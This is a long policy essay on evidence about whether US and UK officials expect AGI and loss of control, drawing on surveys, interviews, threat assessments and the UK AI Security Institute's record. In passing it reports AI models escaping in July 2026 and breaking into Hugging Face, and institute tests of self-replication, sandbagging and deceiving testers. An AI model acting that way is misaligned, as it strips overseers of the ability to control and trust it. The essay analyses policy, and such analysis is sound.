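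The auditors asked about rules and staffing, and a department could neglect this office whether or not its people expected AGI. But their findings are a useful check on the IST survey. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The roughly 45 people in IST's sample with Defense Department experience may have been deeply worried about control, but the department's strategy prioritized speed.

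Officials who buy and protect computer systems think about more immediate problems. In April 2026 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton polled 105 federal decision-makers in IT and cybersecurity. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap*, 58% said their agencies were using or testing AI agents, but only 28% were highly confident that they could do so securely. Their main worry was that hackers would use AI to exploit software flaws faster. Booz Allen sells services to the government and asked about security over the next year or so, so the poll doesn't show what these officials think about AGI.

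IST's respondents had little confidence that American institutions were ready for advanced AI, but this view may not be specific to officials. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything except that governments were failing to keep up with AI. The officials may therefore have been repeating a common opinion rather than describing what they had seen at work.

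### Interviews with individual officials

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which makes it easier to find out what someone means by AGI or by losing control. Early in 2026 the business magazine *Fast Company* interviewed officials who were sceptical of superintelligence. Their views help balance the IST survey, but a reporter also chooses whom to call, so the selection could be skewed in the opposite direction. Several IST respondents also said that AGI and superintelligence were not useful ideas for making policy, and some suspected companies of changing the definitions to attract investors. Both sets of answers could be accurate if some officials take these ideas seriously and others don't, but we can't tell from either set which group is bigger.

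In August 2025 Dean Ball, like Ben Buchanan before him, gave a long interview soon after leaving the White House. Ball had been the main drafter of the AI Action Plan at Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, is mostly about how the White House works, but several of his observations affect how we should read other evidence about officials' beliefs.

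Ball said that many people in government were "genuinely pre-paradigmatic" about AI, meaning that they had no settled way of thinking about it. If so, asking them whether they believe in AGI assumes that they have an opinion. An official who has never considered the question can still enter a year in a survey, and the answer will look just like a considered forecast. IST let people answer "unsure" to some questions, and 24% did so when asked how much catastrophic risk was acceptable.

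He also said that the White House chief of staff looked about ten days ahead, and that anything later was "impossibly far away". Someone in that job could believe that AGI will arrive in 2032 and still never spend an hour on it. Allison made a similar point about presidents. Inaction by senior officials is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than inaction by a planning office.

Ball said that agencies comment on a draft and ask for changes, and that the person who "holds the pen" decides between conflicting requests. He held the pen for most of the work on the Action Plan. The finished plan committed the administration, but where departments disagreed, its wording may reflect the judgment of one adviser who left soon afterwards.

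He recalled that the personnel office tested whether candidates could predict what position the President would take on an issue and explain why. If the White House selects political appointees partly for their ability to anticipate Trump's views, their survey answers will tend to resemble his, and their agreement with him adds little new evidence.

Ball's best-known remark was that "the deep state is totally real". As an example, he described receiving memos with a recommendation, two hours to approve it and none of the background. He took this as officials doing whatever they wanted, but it could equally result from large organisations following their routines and sending papers up at the last minute. Either way, a White House signature on such a memo is poor evidence that anyone there had thought about its contents.

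This account comes from one man who worked in the White House for a few months, liked his colleagues and admired how they ran things. It is good evidence of how the Action Plan came about, but weaker evidence of what officials in the departments believed.

### What the intelligence agencies have published

American intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, which lists dangers to the country, from foreign armies to drug cartels. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) went through the 2026 edition and found three passages on the dangers of AI, none of which mentions superintelligence or human extinction. He concluded that the agencies think AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there", and he agrees.

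Two of the three passages fit his conclusion less well than he suggests. In one, the agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines". In the other, they call for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before organisations deploy some applications widely. The agencies may have been thinking of drones that choose their own targets, but they had noticed that AI could be dangerous because of what it does by itself, which is a new kind of threat rather than an old one with better technology.

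The Department of Homeland Security's most recent threat assessment supports Klippenstein better. It describes AI as "adding layers of complexity" to existing threats, and lists disinformation, cybercrime, extremism, the spread of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, and attacks on AI systems. But the department finished it in September 2024, long before Mythos or the escapes of July 2026.

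Klippenstein also cites a study that the think tank RAND wrote for the same department after Congress ordered a review of global catastrophic risks. RAND's researchers thought AI could add "entropy and chaos" to existing problems even without superintelligence. That is a reason to worry about ordinary AI now, not a prediction that superintelligence will never come. RAND does much of its work for the government, but it is a contractor, and its researchers don't speak for the department.

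The Annual Threat Assessment's omission of superintelligence is weak evidence that intelligence officials do not believe it is coming. Analysts who thought AGI would probably arrive in 2032 might still leave it out of a list of current threats, especially when 18 agencies have to agree on the text. The agencies may also have told the President more in private, since the public edition is unclassified. The assessment does show that they had not made AGI one of their main public warnings, which they could have done if their leaders had been as worried as some of IST's respondents.

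### Exercises that assume AGI has arrived

Another method is to tell officials, as part of an exercise, that AGI has arrived and see what they do. RAND runs such exercises, in which players act as the President's senior advisers during a crisis. Jake Sullivan's classified 2022 exercise is another example.

Such exercises can reveal things people can't easily report in a survey. An official who sincerely supports international cooperation on AI may still vote to keep everything secret from allies during a simulated crisis. Players may also discover that nobody in the room has the legal power to shut down a data centre. IST's respondents described a similar gap when they said the government had no process for acting on a warning that people were losing control.

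But in these exercises, the organisers decide that AGI exists. A player who treats it as an emergency is following the scenario, as in a pandemic exercise, and may still think AGI is far-fetched. Exercises are therefore good evidence of what officials would do if they believed in AGI, but almost no evidence of whether they believe in it. Players also know that their mistakes have no real consequences, and people who spend a day on an AGI exercise are probably more interested in the subject than most.

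An exercise can also change its players' minds. An official who spends a day playing the national security adviser in an AI crisis may rate such a crisis as more likely in the next survey. IST drew on exercises and crisis simulations when writing its questions, so its survey and the exercises are not entirely independent sources, even if no one took part in both.

### Why the answers differ

IST's respondents seem much more worried than the intelligence agencies, but much of the difference comes from the questions IST asked. When IST asked for the top threats from AI, 72% of respondents included deliberate misuse, such as biological or cyber weapons, among their top three. Disinformation came next with 51%, followed by security flaws in AI systems with 39%. Homeland Security's list covers all of these. The main threat missing from that list was people gradually handing over decisions to AI,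 also with 39%. The two groups therefore gave roughly the same answer to roughly the same question. The alarming numbers appeared only when IST asked for the probability of losing control, which the agencies' public assessments don't give.

The comparison with Trump also depends on which question is asked. Most of IST's respondents thought extinction very unlikely, so his lack of concern about it doesn't set him far apart from them. They disagreed with him more clearly about losing control of AI, which nearly nine in ten gave at least a 10% chance.

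Timing probably explains part of the difference between IST's respondents and the officials *Fast Company* interviewed. *Fast Company* did its interviews before the public learned about Mythos in April 2026, and IST began its survey a few weeks later. Several of IST's respondents said their own timelines had shortened in recent months. The survey closed just before news broke of the attack on Hugging Face, which Tkeshelashvili said she was sure would have influenced the results.

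It is harder to say how much officials' views depend on their agency. About 20 of IST's respondents had worked in intelligence. The mild wording of the Annual Threat Assessment would look like caution and compromise if they were as worried as the other respondents, and like the agencies' real view if they were much less worried. IST has the data to check this roughly, but with only 20 people it could detect only a large difference.

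Senior officials may be more likely to expect AGI because they hear directly from the heads of AI companies. But seniority could also have the opposite effect, because they have less time to think about anything that isn't urgent and more to lose by sounding eccentric. IST's sample included very senior people, but many of the best-known posts it lists were ones they no longer held, so an apparent effect of seniority could be an effect of having left the government.

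Self-selection affects every source here except the GAO audit and the official documents. It can understate officials' worry as well as exaggerate it. An official who thinks AI companies are exaggerating may be eager to tell a reporter, while one who is frightened by something classified may refuse to talk. The best way to separate these causes would be to put IST's questions to a random sample of serving officials in several departments. The government could do this fairly cheaply, but an outside researcher would struggle to get the list of names.

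### Which sources can show change

To find out whether officials are becoming more worried, researchers have to ask the same question at least twice, either of the same people or of people chosen in the same way. In the invented example, 43% of those who replied were worried. Suppose the think tank repeats the survey a year later, when AI is in the news and 20% of the unworried officials reply instead of 10%. It now receives 60 replies from worried officials and 160 from others, and reports that worry has fallen from 43% to 27%, even though no official has changed their mind.

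| Source | Repeated? | What change it can show |
|---|---|---|
| IST survey | Not yet | None, though it can serve as a baseline for 2026 |
| Surveys of local officials | 2022 and 2023 | Change in local policymakers' views after ChatGPT |
| *Fast Company* and Ball interviews | No | Only what people remember about how their views changed |
| Annual Threat Assessment | Every year | Change in the wording that the agencies agree on |
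| RAND's exercises | More than once | Change in players' choices, if the scenario and the kind of players stay the same |
| GAO audits | From time to time | Progress on staffing and rules |

The local surveys have the best design in the table for measuring a change of opinion, but they cover officials with little influence over AGI. Their second wave is also three years old, a long time in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute already repeats a survey of forecasters every few months. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, while IST was still collecting answers. The institute asked for forecasts of harms from AI, including under particular scenarios for how fast AI might progress. If estimates of danger rise, the institute can therefore tell whether forecasters now expect faster progress or now consider the same amount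 of progress more dangerous.

Using this method with officials would answer several questions that the 2026 survey leaves open. If IST surveyed the same 111 people again, it could see whether the July escapes had raised their estimates of the chance of losing control, and whether those estimates had changed differently among people still in government and people who had left. Many of them would have to agree to spend another 50 minutes on the survey, and those who had stopped worrying might be the most likely to refuse.

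## Britain's AI institute and its changing ministers

In 2023 Britain became the first country to set up a state institute for testing frontier AI models. The institute has since outlasted a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister. Researchers can therefore compare its record with what ministers said at the time, to see which was the better guide to what the government did next.

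### Sunak's warning and the founding of the institute

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, spoke about the risks of AI at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. In the passage that The Herald quotes, he listed weapons, terrorism and crime before turning to the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which "humanity could lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence. He added that people shouldn't lose sleep over this "right now", according to HuffPost UK's *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak*.

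Unlike von der Leyen in 2025, Sunak had staff work to draw on. The government published an intelligence assessment alongside his speech, which warned of "significant potential for technological surprise". The Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and Cabinet, released a paper on the future risks of frontier AI with five scenarios for 2030. In one, a company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In another, AI disappoints. According to the paper, there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. Sunak's wording in the speech was close to the paper's.

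A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China signed a declaration on AI safety, and he launched the AI Safety Institute. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gives several reasons for creating it. Companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and some national security tests needed secret knowledge that only governments had. Ministers needed to understand the technology better to make good policy. None of these reasons depends on a forecast of AGI. Critics still thought Sunak had focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on harm that AI was already doing, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*.

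After the summit, which could have been mostly for show, the institute hired people who were hard to recruit. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. They had tested public models for hacking skills, knowledge of chemistry and biology, strength of safeguards, and ability to act autonomously. The first two subjects would interest any security service, so the autonomy tests are better evidence that somebody in government was thinking about AI that might act against its users' wishes.

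### Labour's growth plan and the new name

Labour won the July 2024 election. Its manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, a pledge quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The new government's first big statement on AI, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, focused instead on growth, computing power and getting public services to use AI.

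A month later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. "We reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," he said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. His examples of harm were hackers, fraudsters and people using AI to plan violence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

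Kyle still expressed concern about loss of control, although the institute's name and the line about doomsayers could easily have suggested that Britain had stopped worrying about it. He said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and the press release quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". In a letter to Parliament that year, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He was telling legislators that the research would go on while presenting Britain to an international audience as open for business.

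He kept his promise about the work. After the renaming, the institute continued to test whether models could copy themselves or deceive their testers. It also ran the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including money from partners, according to the AI Security Institute. The government would have had little reason to fund this work if it expected only ordinary software.

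### The missing bill and the official line on AGI

Labour's promised law was much slower to appear, and the LabourList article complained in December 2025 that the government had still not introduced a bill. In January 2026 Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, asked in the House of Lords about the government's promise to "consult and legislate" on AGI and superintelligence, according to Hansard, Parliament's official record. Her wording was more specific than the manifesto pledge, which concerned the most powerful models and did not mention AGI.

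By then, ministers had settled on a standard answer about AGI. On 17 December 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister, wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Five weeks later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, used nearly the same words in a written answer on AGI safety. An analyst shouldn't count these as independent opinions, because officials draft such answers and reuse approved text.

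The formula is the closest any government in these cases came to officially stating that it takes AGI seriously, but it commits Britain to little beyond the view that AGI is possible. It gives no date and doesn't indicate whether Britain wants or fears AGI. Lloyd gave a longer answer on 29 January, when Lord Hunt, a Labour peer helped by the campaign group ControlAI, asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Her answer, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), began with AI's "transformative potential" for science, public services and growth.

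Few in Parliament were pressing ministers to say when AGI would arrive. In a Lords exchange on 3 February, recorded in Hansard, the Conservative peer Lord Ranger said, without giving a source, that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He said the government should concentrate on helping small AI companies now.

Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, came closer to a forecast in April. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), she told a defence think tank that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. She said that if the trend continued, by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what took software engineers weeks. Her numbers resemble the institute's. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was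 doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less. If Kendall got her numbers from the institute, its measurements had reached the Cabinet, but she had applied a result about hacking more broadly, to AI in general. She drew conclusions about economic and military power and British control of technology, and didn't mention machines escaping control in that part of the speech.

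Narayan's language became much grander in the autumn. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, had given him a seat in Cabinet. On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". His position may not have changed as much since the cautious formula of January as this wording suggests. He didn't define the term, and two weeks earlier Trump had ordered American agencies to use it for all AI. Narayan had been negotiating with Washington for weeks and may have picked up its vocabulary.

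He was clearer with AI companies, telling them "do not release the system" if they couldn't adequately control the risks. But he had no legal power to make them obey. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, pointed out that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported.

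### The institute's money, staff and findings

Sunak's government had put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. By late 2026 the institute's American counterpart received about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year, from a much smaller economy. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October the government promised the institute another £120 million.

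| Year | What ministers emphasised | The institute's resources | Its work on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Loss of control as an unlikely, extreme case | £100 million for the taskforce that preceded it | Founded to test advanced models |
| 2024 | Binding rules, promised by Labour before the election | More than 30 researchers by May | First published results on autonomous behaviour |
| 2025 | Growth, crime and national security | A new team on criminal misuse | Trend report on self-replication and deception |
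| 2026 | Uncertainty about AGI, then a "tipping point" | More than 100 technical experts, and £120 million extra | Warning to the prime minister about AI that improves itself |

The institute's staff grew steadily while ministers' emphasis kept changing. In February 2025, an observer judging by ministers' speeches would have expected research on control to shrink, but it grew, as the institute's hiring had indicated.

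The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, based on two years of tests, is the most detailed public evidence of what the staff thought. The researchers tested models for skills they would need to escape control. One is self-replication. On simplified versions of the steps needed to copy a model to other computers, models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Another is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Models could sometimes do this when told to, but the researchers had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to sandbag or copy themselves.

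These findings are evidence that the institute took loss of control seriously enough to measure it, but not that its staff expected it to happen. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the work as a way to put "hard numbers" into a speculative debate, and the researchers made no policy recommendations. A body with that role can document a growing danger for years without anyone having to decide how to respond.

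The £60 million budget is also small for the Treasury, at about £1 in every £20,000 that the British state spends. A finance minister who thought there was a 2% chance of AGI within ten years could approve it as cheap insurance, and one who doubted AGI altogether could approve it just for better protection from hackers. The government gave £500 million to its Sovereign AI Unit, set up to help British AI companies become "national AI champions", a minister told the Lords in January (Hansard).

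### Burnham and the institute's letter

The *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judged that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. In September, on the day an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Burnham told MPs that AI posed risks to national security but could also be "the source of solutions", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

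Burnham was far more alarmed on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of parliamentary committees. He read out parts of a letter from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" whether this would lead to recursive self-improvement without human involvement. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and said current safety methods had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

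The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that Burnham quoted the directors' uncertainty faithfully. He was more forceful in the same day's press release, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which quotes him as saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He used neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" there, but a system that can do all the work of building its successor would be close to AGI by most definitions. His claim was therefore bigger and more precise than Narayan's "age of super intelligence".

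The letter and the speech aren't independent evidence. Burnham received the letter the day before the hearing, asked the institute to publish it, and said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, so the directors probably knew what the letter was for. He had also just spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and said that even people in the laboratories were becoming worried. The week before, a cyberattack had disabled some services of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), and investigators suspected that the attackers had used AI. The attack gave good reason to worry about criminals but was not evidence about recursive self-improvement.

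Burnham proposed four principles, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI in good hands. He wants the G20 countries to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. Calling for an international agreement is easy, but this call carried some diplomatic risk. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That same month the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Burnham had good reason not to annoy Washington again, because Britain had only just regained access after weeks of lobbying by Narayan.

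### How far the institute's concern spread

The institute may be evidence that the British state took AGI seriously all along, whatever ministers were saying. Or it may have been a single specialist body that worried about advanced AI while the rest of central government planned for useful software and more capable hackers.

The institute sits inside a government department, and from 2025 it worked with the Home Office, the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, dividing her time between the two jobs. Her brief included preparing for "transformative AI", according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

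But most of these links were not about AGI. The Home Office wanted help with crime, and the defence and cyber bodies wanted help with weapons and hacking. Leung's appointment gave the institute direct access to Starmer, but when Burnham arrived less than a year later, he still had to learn the subject quickly.

The best evidence that the concern had spread comes from MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Its head warned of future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", which a peer quoted in the Lords (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). This is loss of control in the strict sense, raised by an agency that usually deals with spies and terrorists. A committee of MPs, by contrast, cited his October 2026 threat update for its remarks on hostile people using AI for reconnaissance, attacks and biological weapons.

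In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked Kendall's department how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan replied by attributing the concern to "many experts" and describing the institute's research. This is a small sign that the subject was still left to specialists, since it is natural to point to them in that case.

Autumn spending also went mostly towards familiar threats. The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. If the institute's £120 million is part of that, it accounts for about a quarter. The main bill before Parliament, on cyber security, would be useful even if AI never improved beyond its 2026 level. It would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

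MPs found that Britain lacked laws where they would matter most for AGI. Twelve days before Burnham's warning, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praised the institute but pointed out that it depended on companies' goodwill. The institute could not insist on seeing a model before release, make a company report an accident, or stop a launch. The committee also said there were weak controls on how companies train models and use them internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. It wanted a separate regulator with power to pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

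MPs had trouble reaching the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to de Zoete that it had asked to meet the institute's staff in July 2026 and that the request went unconfirmed until September. The institute may have been busy, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that month. Its staff gave evidence in October on a panel with senior officials.

Until late 2026, the second reading fits better. The institute's staff measured the skills a model would need to escape control and published the results, yet for more than two years Labour ministers put off the law their manifesto had promised. Politicians who expected AGI within a few years might also have delayed the law, for fear of driving AI companies away or angering Washington. But they would probably have made other preparations, and there is little sign that departments such as the Treasury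 or the DWP had planned for machines that could do most desk work. The government did publish an assessment of AI's effects on the labour market in January 2026, which is a start, but ordinary automation would be reason enough for one.

The institute's work in 2025 was therefore a good guide to what a prime minister would eventually say, but not to what the government would require of companies. Governments often pay experts to study a danger without having decided to act on it, as the Government Office for Science routinely does.

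Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI could spread the concern to other ministers, because he will chair it himself. Politico's Andrew McDonald had called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander", and a committee would give other ministers a reason to learn. As with the Pentagon's committee on AGI, its existence is weaker evidence of how the government sees AGI than what its members do afterwards. Ministers who expected ordinary software could still spend more on cyber defence, but they would have little reason to propose a bill that let officials halt a training run.
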